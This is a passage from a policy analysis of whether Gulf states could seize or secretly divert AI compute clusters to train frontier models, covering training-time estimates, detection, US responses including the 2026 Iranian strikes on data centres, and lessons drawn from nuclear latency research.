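Both countries are short of people who have trained models on this scale, and most of those people work for the companies a seizure would antagonise. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15 percent of the AI specialists in the UAE were educated there, compared with more than half of those in Saudi Arabia. Many of the UAE's specialists could therefore leave in a crisis. Money can attract replacements in peacetime, but recruiting would be much harder after a break with the United States.

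The UAE has more experience than this suggests. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion weights. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, using up to 4,096 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for about 7 million chip-hours. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and token, which gives:

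6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. Given the A100's peak speed, the figure implies utilisation of nearly 50 percent, higher than the examples above assume. But the institute rented the chips from Amazon, which kept the machines running. Stargate UAE's first phase would have almost 200 times the computing power of those 4,096 chips, and keeping utilisation high becomes harder as more chips work together.

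The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 built K2 Think, which has only 32 billion weights, by further training Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They released it in September 2025. In January 2026 the university released a second version, based on a model it had trained itself. Emirati teams have trained models from scratch and improved other developers' models, but neither Falcon 180B nor K2 Think shows that they could manage a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

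### Starting from an open-weight model

A host could skip most of the work by starting from the best open-weight models, which are fairly close to the frontier. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ for other abilities.

Further training would adapt the model to the host's purposes, such as government work in Arabic or cyber operations. No published figure establishes how much compute this needs. Suppose the host uses a tenth of the operations that went into training Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁵, all for reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would complete this training in about 23 days.

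This training would probably improve the model on the chosen tasks without closing the overall gap, because the leading companies give the same kind of training to stronger starting models. They also have better models than the ones they have released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

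Training from scratch would probably leave the host further behind. A team that repeated Grok 4's run with the methods used then would get a model like those of mid-2025, well over a year behind the frontier by December 2026. Newer public methods would help. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. A capable team might use such gains to get within a year of the frontier, but a first attempt at this scale could easily do worse.

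| Route, on 200 MW | Operations | Time on the cluster | Estimated position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of an open-weight model | 5 × 10²⁵, as an illustration | About 3 weeks, plus preparation | About six months behind the best released models |
| Training from scratch | 5 × 10²⁶ | 11 weeks for the final run; about 11 months with experiments at MiniMax's ratio | A year or more behind |

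Training a model from scratch makes sense mainly for a state that wants independence. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a Gulf government might worry that a foreign model has hidden behaviour or that its developers will stop releasing new ones. Training its own would also give the government a team able to build the next model. A government that only wanted the most capable model soon would do better to start from an open one.

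That choice weakens the case for seizure. In November 2025, Humain won approval to buy 35,000 chips, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s at 2.5 each. Those chips could complete the same further training in about 67 days. A seized 200 MW cluster would therefore save only six weeks, and gaining working control of it could take longer. A foreign-run cluster adds much more if the state wants to train from scratch or run a very large number of copies of a model.

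A host could also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a form of the distillation described earlier. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose, according to Denain and Wu. A Gulf company would have to collect such data before the break, while it still had access to American models.

### Carnegie's thresholds and today's largest clusters

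In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged the Gulf deals against three amounts of compute. The lowest, 320,000 H100-equivalents, is what a foreign company with strict security could have bought by 2027 under the Biden-era rule that Trump withdrew. They expected that amount to leave the buyer about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier. The other two, introduced earlier, are 400,000 for frontier-scale data centres and one million for the world's largest training cluster.

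The largest AI data centre at the time reportedly had about 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. The latest record it observed was 760,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026, and it projected 1.1 million at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 from July.

| H100-equivalents | Compared with the largest site in May 2025 | Share of Colossus 2's projected 1.1 million | When the largest site passed this level |
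|---|---|---|---|
| 253,000 (Stargate UAE, first 200 MW) | 1.3 times | 23 percent | June 2025 |
| 320,000 | 1.6 times | 29 percent | October 2025 |
| 400,000 | 2 times | 36 percent | December 2025 |
| 1 million | 5 times | 91 percent | July 2026, as projected |

A Gulf company with 320,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 would be about 14 months behind the largest site, close to the lag that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted. The 400,000 mark has become outdated faster. It was twice the size of the world's largest cluster when they wrote, but is now little more than a third of the size of the largest. Officials who keep using it as a warning threshold would be guarding against a cluster of the size leading companies had a year ago.

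The threshold is still a large amount of compute. At 30 percent utilisation, 400,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 49 days. Whether that matters depends on whether Washington wants to stop a Gulf state from reaching the frontier or some fixed level of capability.

The full Stargate UAE would be much closer in capacity to the largest sites. Epoch AI expects it to be complete only three months after the largest site passes 2 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion would still have almost twice its capacity by then. Comparing single sites also understates the leading companies' resources, since they can spread their experiments over many sites. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, nearly seven times the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

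### How a cut-off cluster loses value

If the United States stopped supplying chips and parts after a seizure, the cluster would begin to shrink. Faults in the processors or their memory caused roughly half of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. If each of these faults had required a new chip, Meta would have had to replace about 8 or 9 percent of its chips a year. That probably overstates permanent losses, because engineers can clear some faults by restarting or repairing a machine. But an embargo would also cut off network parts and power equipment, and one broken part can idle several working chips.

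At a loss of 9 percent a year, a cluster would keep 91 percent of its chips after one year and 83 percent after two. A training run of several months could therefore finish with little delay. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the working life of AI chips at three to five years, so a host could probably finish one or two generations of models before wear became its main problem.

The cluster would lose its relative position much sooner. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, probably as of late 2025. Epoch AI measured growth of 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 44 million by the end of 2026 and 116 million a year later. The table applies that growth rate to a cluster that receives no new chips.

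| Cluster and date of cut-off | Share of world compute at cut-off | After one year | After two years | After two years, with 9 percent of chips failing each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW, end of 2026 | 0.57 percent | 0.22 percent | 0.08 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Full 1 GW, start of 2028 | 1.75 percent | 0.67 percent | 0.26 percent | 0.21 percent |

Almost all of the decline comes from growth in compute elsewhere, and chip failures add little. Growth may slow, but even if world compute only doubled each year, the first phase's share would drop to 0.14 percent after two years. Chip sales suggest that fast growth will continue for now. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

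World capacity to run AI agents, which complete long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the same year that total compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI. A host that wanted to run large numbers of agents on old chips would therefore fall behind sooner than the shares in the table suggest.

Better methods partly make up for this. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as Egan reports, then after one year the cluster could train a model of the same quality in about a third of the time. A 77-day run would shrink to about 27 days, or 30 after allowing for failed chips. The host would need to learn the new methods, but it could do so from publications and open-weight models even under an embargo. A cut-off cluster can therefore become more useful for reaching a fixed level of capability even as the host falls further behind the frontier.

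Enriched uranium keeps its value far better than a seized cluster would. U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't increase when other countries enrich faster. A state can store the material for a decade and then resume its programme where it stopped. If a state seized a cluster and waited two years, it would still have most of the machines, but their share of the world's AI compute would have fallen by more than four fifths. A government that wanted a frontier model would therefore have to start training almost as soon as it took control.

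## How soon others would notice and what they could do

A host that rushed into training would leave other states less time to stop it. They would learn of an open seizure within hours, because the operator's staff abroad would lose contact with the machines. Quiet diversion could go on for months before anyone outside the host government knew. Outsiders would have to detect it from the operator's records, inspections, export paperwork and indirect signs such as power use.

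### Signs of quiet diversion

The operator's records are the most informative because its management software logs which account uses which chips, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange. A large training run stands out because it keeps the same thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas chips that answer queries work in small groups and their use follows daily demand. The operator can see this pattern without reading the customer's data, but it may not learn who will get the finished model. A ministry could rent the chips through a local company and describe the job as commercial research. If a national company runs the cluster, the host country also controls the logs.

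Inspectors can detect smuggling by counting chips and comparing serial numbers with sales records, because a smuggled chip is missing from its rack. A chip diverted to other work stays in its rack, so inspectors would need the right to read logs and question engineers to find out what it has been computing.

A data centre's power use is hard to hide, but it is also hard to tell from it what the chips are doing. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. On that basis, Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would add about 1 percent to national demand, and a diverted tenth of that capacity would use only 0.1 percent. Satellites can detect the heat of a working data centre, but busy chips draw similar amounts of power whether they are training a model or answering queries. Training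 makes a site's consumption swing because thousands of chips start and pause together. The grid operator could notice these swings, but in the Gulf it belongs to the host state.

Others might learn of a secret run sooner through the people working on it. It would need experienced engineers for months, and many of them would be foreigners with former colleagues at American companies.

### What the United States can still see in the UAE

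American officials can track chips into the UAE more easily than they can monitor how the chips are used there. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country who works with Emirati authorities against illegal procurement. The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, still requires exporters to keep records of shipments made under a licence or licence exception. The law firm Skadden's client note *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking end users, end uses and sanctions lists. But the rule does not require approved recipients to report what they compute.

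Since 19 November 2026, a further BIS rule has required a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

The threshold is low enough that roughly 760 H100s would reach it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The rule also covers a data centre that begins serving such customers after its chips have arrived.

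The new control is in part 744 of the export regulations, which the July exemption does not override. G42 and Core42 therefore appear to need permission again before supplying large Chinese customers, which restores some of what critics said the July rule had removed. The control does not affect the host's own use, so an Emirati ministry could train a model on 100,000 chips without triggering it.

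The US government depends on American operators and on G42's voluntary monitoring system to learn about workloads, and that system may not cover clusters that ministries buy for themselves. In Saudi Arabia, the US government can still write reporting duties into Humain's licences.

Even clear evidence of a national training run might not lead to quick action. Secret enrichment by a country that has joined the NPT breaches its obligations, but no published agreement forbids the UAE or Saudi Arabia from training a frontier model. American officials would therefore first have to decide whether to object.

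### Withdrawing access, chips and investment

The operator could act first. An American company could close a suspicious account within minutes and stop providing support the same day. This would probably be enough to stop quiet diversion at an American-run site, because the host would lose its compute unless it was prepared to seize the cluster openly. After an open seizure, the same steps would delay the host at an American-run site, but a cluster run by G42 or Humain could keep working for some time without outside support.

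An operator could close one account with little loss, but if it left the country it would lose its regional business and disrupt services that residents use. Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* describes TAMM, an Abu Dhabi government platform that runs on Microsoft's Azure and G42's systems. It provides 950 services, including health care access and licence renewals, to 2.5 million residents. This dependence would give Microsoft strong leverage over the government, but also a strong reason to be sure of its evidence before using that leverage.

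Washington could stop chip deliveries within days. BIS released its November rule on the 15th and brought it into force four days later, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit. A ban would not slow a training run on chips the host already had. It would start to constrain the host only when it wanted to train a second, larger model, and by then American suppliers would have lost billions of dollars in sales. The American partners would also be left with an unfinished project. The Straits Times puts the cost of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt at $30 billion.

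Sanctions take longer to work. A US president can freeze a company's American assets by executive order in a day, but economic pressure may take months to change a government's policy, and sometimes it never does. Russian airlines were still flying their Western jets years after sanctions began.

Gulf money makes sanctions unusually expensive for the United States. The Federal Register notice values Emirati investment in the country at more than $1 trillion. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026, and that state-backed Gulf investors are significant backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. A freeze could cut off future funding for the American developers that Washington wants to keep ahead, though it would not take back money they had already spent.

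### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks in 2026 showed how easily a data centre can be disabled. On 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked it, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The next day its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

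Latitude Media describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. Banking services, payment platforms and consumer apps across the region went offline. Both of Amazon's affected cloud regions were "hard down", according to an internal memo. Fattah and colleagues report that Iran claimed missile strikes on two Amazon sites in Bahrain in July, and that satellite images showed damage at both.

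Much of the damage proved permanent. In September, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore one of the three zones (separate groups of data centres) in its UAE cloud region. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently.

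The March strikes affected only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centres, according to Latitude Media, and those three were ordinary cloud sites. A training cluster may be easier to stop, because a large training run needs most of its chips, their network and their cooling at the same time, while a cloud provider can move customers to an undamaged zone. The host could restart the run from a saved copy only if it had enough working chips elsewhere.

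In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has also targeted it.

### Sabotage or attack by the United States

The United States has better weapons than the drones Iran used, and its companies have inside knowledge of the sites. It could probably disable a Gulf cluster within minutes of an order to attack, though deciding to attack could take weeks. Sabotage, such as tampering with the software that controls the cooling, might take months to prepare unless officials had arranged access in advance. The host might repair the software within days, but replacing a destroyed transformer could take many months.

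Undersea cables would be a poor target, because a training run uses data already stored on site and would continue if they were cut. Cutting them would instead hurt the cluster's foreign customers. Marks notes that damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

An attack would have to come before training ended. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. Once the host had copied the finished model to another site, bombing the cluster would limit how many instances the host could run, but the host would still have the model.

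An attack on a cluster in the UAE would do enormous political damage. American forces would be unlikely to keep using Al Dhafra after bombing a site near it, and they have needed bases in the region during the war with Iran. Washington made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and according to the July rule, the country played a key role in the American campaign against Iran. An attack could also kill American engineers and destroy American companies' property, and other allies that host such clusters would wonder whether theirs could be attacked too. A president would probably order an attack only if the model itself seemed a grave danger.

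The times in the table are estimates, and the costs are those to the United States.

| Response | Time to carry out | Effect on a run already under way | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts and ending support | Minutes to days | Ends quiet use of an American-run site; little early effect on a national company's cluster | The operator's regional business |
| Stopping chip deliveries | Days | None | Lost sales and unfinished projects |
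| Sanctions | Days to impose, months to hurt | None directly | Gulf investment in American AI |
| Sabotage | Weeks to months | A halt of days to many months | Retaliation if the host finds out |
| Military attack | Weeks to decide, minutes to carry out | Probably ends it | Bases, lives and the alliance |

### Responses compared with the response window

Whether these responses would be quick enough depends on the cluster. The next table assumes a training run the size of Grok 4's and a host that has already prepared its data, code and team. For hidden runs, it assumes others notice after one to three months. This is a guess, though close to the two or three months Heinonen allowed for confirming hidden enrichment in Iran.

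| Case | Breakout time | Time until others notice | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW | 3.5 to 8.5 months | Hours | 3.5 to 8.5 months |
| Open seizure of 50 MW run by Amazon in Saudi Arabia | 18 to 27 months | Hours | 18 to 27 months |
| Secret run on 35,000 chips owned by Humain | 7 to 8 months | 1 to 3 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Secret run on a tenth of the full Stargate UAE, from 2028 | 3 months | 1 to 3 months | 0 to 2 months |

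The Amazon case uses the company's latest plan, which Fattah and colleagues report is for up to 50 MW in the Saudi AI Zone by 2028. The 150,000 chips announced earlier would need far more power. At Just Security's ratio of chips to power, 50 MW would support about 17,500 chips, which would take 15 months to complete the run, too long to be practical.

The case with the shortest window, a host secretly renting a tenth of an American-run campus, is also the simplest to remedy. The operator could close the account, and the host would immediately lose its compute, even if the training run were nearly finished. The host could keep the latest saved copy of the model only if it had already moved that copy elsewhere.

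An open seizure of Stargate UAE would leave other countries more time to respond but fewer useful ways to do it. Withdrawing the American partners' help would cause no further delay, because the estimate of one to six months to gain working control already includes it, and a chip ban would come too late. To stop the training run, the United States would have to disable the site or persuade the Emirati government to back down. If the UAE only trained an existing open-weight model further, the time to respond would fall to between two and seven months, and economic pressure might not work in time.

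Humain's own cluster would be the hardest to influence without force. Washington could refuse the company more chips and threaten sanctions, but it could not cut off access by having an operator close an account.

### Dispersing the campus and building underground

The strikes prompted Emirati officials to rethink the design of the Abu Dhabi campus. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they originally planned a single site of 26 square kilometres. They now expect to spread the later phases across the country and build some facilities underground. They are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, which the UAE has only in its north and northeast. Other measures include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt is due to continue on its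 present site with added protection. G42 says the work is going as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final design.

Marks had argued for a similar change early in the war, so that the loss of one site would reduce a service instead of ending it. Some protection is fairly cheap. Fattah and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that measures such as perimeter walls and server protection add 5 to 7 percent to a data centre's cost. Tunnelling into a mountain would presumably cost much more.

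Dispersal would force an attacker to hit several sites, and rock would shield underground servers. But a data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so even an underground one needs power lines and some cooling equipment at the surface. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect a site against sustained drone swarms or the loss of its power supply. An attacker might therefore be able to shut down a buried cluster but not destroy its chips, in which case the host could restart it after repairs.

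Inspection would suffer more. Analysts now track construction in Abu Dhabi partly by counting buildings and cooling units in satellite images, and they could see much less of a cluster inside a mountain. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and the host would be least willing to admit them to a site that held military data. A design meant to protect the clusters from Iran would also make it easier to hide a national training run from the United States.

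Spreading out the later sites would hinder large training runs less than it first appears. The first gigawatt would remain in one place, with about 2 million H100-equivalents when complete, so a host could still train a very large model there. Combining the later sites would require fast links between them. The capacity of these links would matter more than their length, since a signal crosses 200 kilometres of optical fibre in about a thousandth of a second. After each training step, every site would have to send the others its corrections to the model's weights, about two terabytes for a trillion weights. A link carrying 10 terabits a second would take 1.6 seconds to do this, an acceptable delay if each step takes 20 seconds. Operators would want good links anyway, to move work away from a damaged site, but probably not links this large, so a host planning a combined run would have to build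 them in advance.

### Gan's model of a frozen frontier

The time available for a response would change again if the leading AI powers agreed to stop advancing. Gan's model estimates how long a country six months behind its rival would need to catch up if it secretly resumed research during such a pause. In the model, both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months.

The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by picking up methods that the leader already has, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast at first but slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. With constant speeds, the result is:

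catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. If δ is 0.133 and u is 3.92, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag.

Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Compute quadruples in a year, so the follower's own research doubles in speed. Diffusion stays the same, so u falls by half. The last column comes from the full model, which also includes AI systems that speed up research as they improve.

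| Start of the secret advance | Speed of the follower's own research | u | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 1 | 3.92 | 12.0 months | 12 months |
| After one year | 2 | 1.96 | 8.2 months | 8.61 months |
| After two years | 4 | 0.98 | 5.1 months | 5.74 months |

A deadline for detecting violations can therefore become too long during the pause, even though the gap between the countries has not changed. If the follower cheated after a year and the leader found out ten months later, the leader would have met a one-year deadline, but the follower would already have caught up. Slow responses also shorten the life of the agreement. In Gan's example, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth at month 18.9 if the leader can restart immediately, but at month 14.8 if restarting takes a month.

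The inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the follower's lag and initial catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and has no evidence to guide the choice of values that each government places on survival and control. The results are sensitive to the inputs. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any particular date, because it follows from letting compute grow while frontier capability stays fixed.

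In the model, the follower has a national AI programme close to the frontier and a growing supply of chips. A Gulf host that had seized a cluster would have a less experienced team and, under an embargo, a slowly shrinking number of chips. The figures of 8.61 and 5.74 months are therefore not estimates for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

### What a freeze would do to a seized cluster

A seized cluster loses relative value while the frontier advances, but it may gain value if an agreement freezes the frontier, because the host then has a fixed target. Gan does not draw this inference, but it does apply here. The table illustrates it for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, assuming the site gets no new chips and loses 9 percent of its chips a year. The table starts from a frontier training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's. In the advancing case, the run needed to match the frontier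 grows fivefold each year.

| Start of the host's run | Frontier keeps advancing | Frontier frozen, no new methods | Frontier frozen, public methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 154 days | 154 days | 154 days |
| After one year | 2.3 years | 169 days | 60 days |
| After two years | Almost 13 years | 186 days | 23 days |

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, the rate that Egan reports. A strict pause would stop much of the research behind that trend, so the true figure would probably lie between the last two columns. Even with no new methods, waiting two years would add only about a month to the host's training time. The host could use those years to repair the cluster, train its engineers and run experiments, which it would not have time to do while the frontier was advancing.

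If the leading developers paused and a Gulf host caught up, any lead it gained would not last long. In one of Gan's cases, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. A Gulf host with a fixed cluster would be in a weaker position than that follower, though for some months it might have a model equal to the best in use elsewhere.

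A pause between the leading powers would be incomplete if it ignored clusters in third countries. In the AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. If the United States declared the clusters that its companies run in the Gulf, inspectors could check the workloads there. No current American rule for the UAE requires such checks. Clusters that Gulf governments owned and ran would remain outside the audits unless those governments also joined the agreement.

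## What the nuclear record shows about latency and restraint

A host state that could train a frontier model might still decide not to. Its decision would depend on what its government wanted and stood to lose, which cannot be inferred from estimates of training time. The longest record of governments facing a similar choice comes from nuclear technology. Most countries that built nuclear power stations never tried to build a bomb, but researchers disagree about whether having civilian technology made them less likely to try or simply had no effect.

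### Coming close to a bomb without breaking a rule

In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that within about ten years many countries could come within hours of a bomb without clearly violating their agreements. His essay, *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, appears in a collection edited by Sokolski (2010), *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Inspectors under the NPT check whether a state has diverted nuclear material from civilian use. A state that openly collected the material as fuel for its power stations would not have diverted any of it, so inspectors would have no violation to report.

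Wohlstetter worried most about plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. An electricity programme could hold plutonium in several forms, some much closer to a bomb than others. The costs below are his estimates, in dollars of the time.

| Form of the plutonium | Work left to obtain bomb metal | Cost of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Used reactor fuel | Separate the plutonium by remote control behind thick shielding, then make metal | $75 million to $100 million for separation |
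| Fresh fuel containing plutonium and uranium | Separate the plutonium in a small laboratory, then make metal | $235,000 for separation |
| Plutonium already separated | Make metal, in no more than a week | $1.4 million |

He concluded that inspections protect other countries only if they give enough warning for someone to act. If a state could turn its fuel into a weapon within days, even perfect accounting would come too late. He also saw that a government could build up its stocks for ordinary commercial reasons, without planning a weapon, and "make up its mind later". Latency could therefore turn into hedging and then breakout without any early change that inspectors could see.

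Wohlstetter did not expect every capable state to build nuclear weapons. Around 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow had predicted that a dozen or more countries would have them within about six years. Wohlstetter thought the forecast failed because Snow had treated the ability to build a bomb as a decision to build one. Alliances and security guarantees had left many capable countries with little reason to want a bomb. But he thought that as countries came closer to having one, a weaker reason would be enough.

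Wohlstetter wanted suppliers to stop exporting the most dangerous materials and to punish buyers who misused the rest. India had used Canadian and American help, given for peaceful purposes, in its 1974 nuclear explosion, and he complained that the State Department then made excuses for India. Plutonium fuel later spread to only a few countries, partly because the United States turned against it. His warning may therefore have helped prevent what it described, so it is hard to judge the warning by what happened.

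### Fuhrmann and Miller on civilian nuclear programmes

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received nuclear help were more likely than others to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb. This is consistent with the idea that technical ability makes weapons more tempting. His data covered more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, under which one state gave another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. The effect was strongest for countries that also faced security threats, as Fuhrmann expected, since they had a motive as well as the means. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood.

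Four scholars replied in the same journal the following year, and *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains their replies and a response from Fuhrmann. In his book *Exporting the Bomb*, also published in 2010, Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to a narrower class of help, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If Kroenig is right, selling a country a power station is much less dangerous than selling it an enrichment plant.

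Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked a more specific question than Fuhrmann had. He compared countries that were running or building a power reactor with all other countries, for each year from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's position in a given year | Years observed | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17 percent |
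| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25 percent |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51 percent |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20 percent |

The lower half of the table seems to support Fuhrmann, but the percentages work out to only four programmes started by countries with reactors and 11 by countries without, so a single case can change the result. Iran is one such case. Miller says it began weapons work during its war with Iraq, while construction of its first power reactor was stalled. In a basic model that adjusts only for the passage of time, the link between having reactors and starting a weapons programme is weak, and it weakens further when Miller drops Iran.

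Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build in any case. Miller ran nine statistical models, some of which adjusted for this or for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances. In seven, reactors lowered the odds of seeking weapons, but in none was the effect clearly distinguishable from zero. Among the models that included industry and income, the one least favourable to his argument gave a country with a nuclear energy programme 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year. If the yearly chance were 0.2 percent without a programme, this would raise the chance over 30 years from about 6 percent to about 8 percent. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

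Miller accepts that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases. His data are good evidence against a large effect, but they do not rule out a modest one.

### Whether aid causes interest in weapons or follows from it

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. He counted their agreements as civilian help, whereas Miller counted those countries as having no energy programme. Help with training and research could make a bomb more tempting even if a finished power industry does not.

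The harder problem is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian nuclear help, which provides both skills and an innocent explanation. A statistical study could therefore find that aid comes before weapons programmes even if the aid had no effect on the decision to start them. Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they favour allies, enemies of their enemies and fellow democracies, so recipients differ from other countries before any help arrives.

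The sequence in individual countries supports this doubt. Miller finds that ten of the 17 countries that sought weapons after 1954 had an energy programme at some point during the effort. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors only after their weapons programmes had started. Only Argentina had a reactor producing electricity beforehand, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Miller measured weapons programmes a year after reactors to limit this problem, but a year is a short lag if a government had already been considering weapons for a decade.

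Sweden shows that an interest in nuclear weapons and a nuclear energy programme can influence each other. In the late 1940s the Swedish government designed its energy programme partly to prepare for weapons. By the early 1960s officials had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water made more financial sense. The fuel would come from the United States, along with American inspections, which made Sweden dependent on a supplier that opposed Swedish nuclear weapons.

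### How an energy programme can restrain a state

Miller attributes his result to two political pressures that offset the technical advantage. A visible programme attracts attention, and it gives the state something to lose.

His evidence on attention comes from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments when the country had power reactors, and in 52 percent when it did not. But they were not much more accurate overall about countries with reactors, because they overestimated the programme in 48 percent of those assessments, compared with 15 percent for the others. The declassified assessments may also be unrepresentative. Still, a state that hides everything can gain a lot of time. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and expected any future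 one to depend heavily on a foreign-supplied reactor, but Iraq was turning to secret enrichment.

The United States also sanctioned visible programmes more often. Countries seeking nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme and in 9 percent of the years when they did not.

The second pressure is dependence on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present thought Taiwan must accept American demands over its nuclear work, because they expected nuclear power to supply half of the island's electricity before long and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat to its fuel supply. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though American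 threats to withdraw military protection and aid also played a large part.

These pressures failed in several cases. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that later made bomb material. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them because it had other strategic priorities. A dependent state can therefore still break out if its supplier needs it for something else.

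According to the Belfer Center's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller gave another reason for restraint in a seminar on the same research: an energy programme lets a government hedge, so it may feel less need to build a weapon. The reactor data cannot establish this, because they do not distinguish countries that are hedging from countries with no interest in weapons.

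### What latency brings a state

In *Almost Nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) measured latency with a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. These plants are a better measure than reactors, which many countries run without being able to make bomb material. The dataset let researchers compare states that had the critical technology with states that did not, whatever the plants' official purpose. In an early use of the data, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a latent state.

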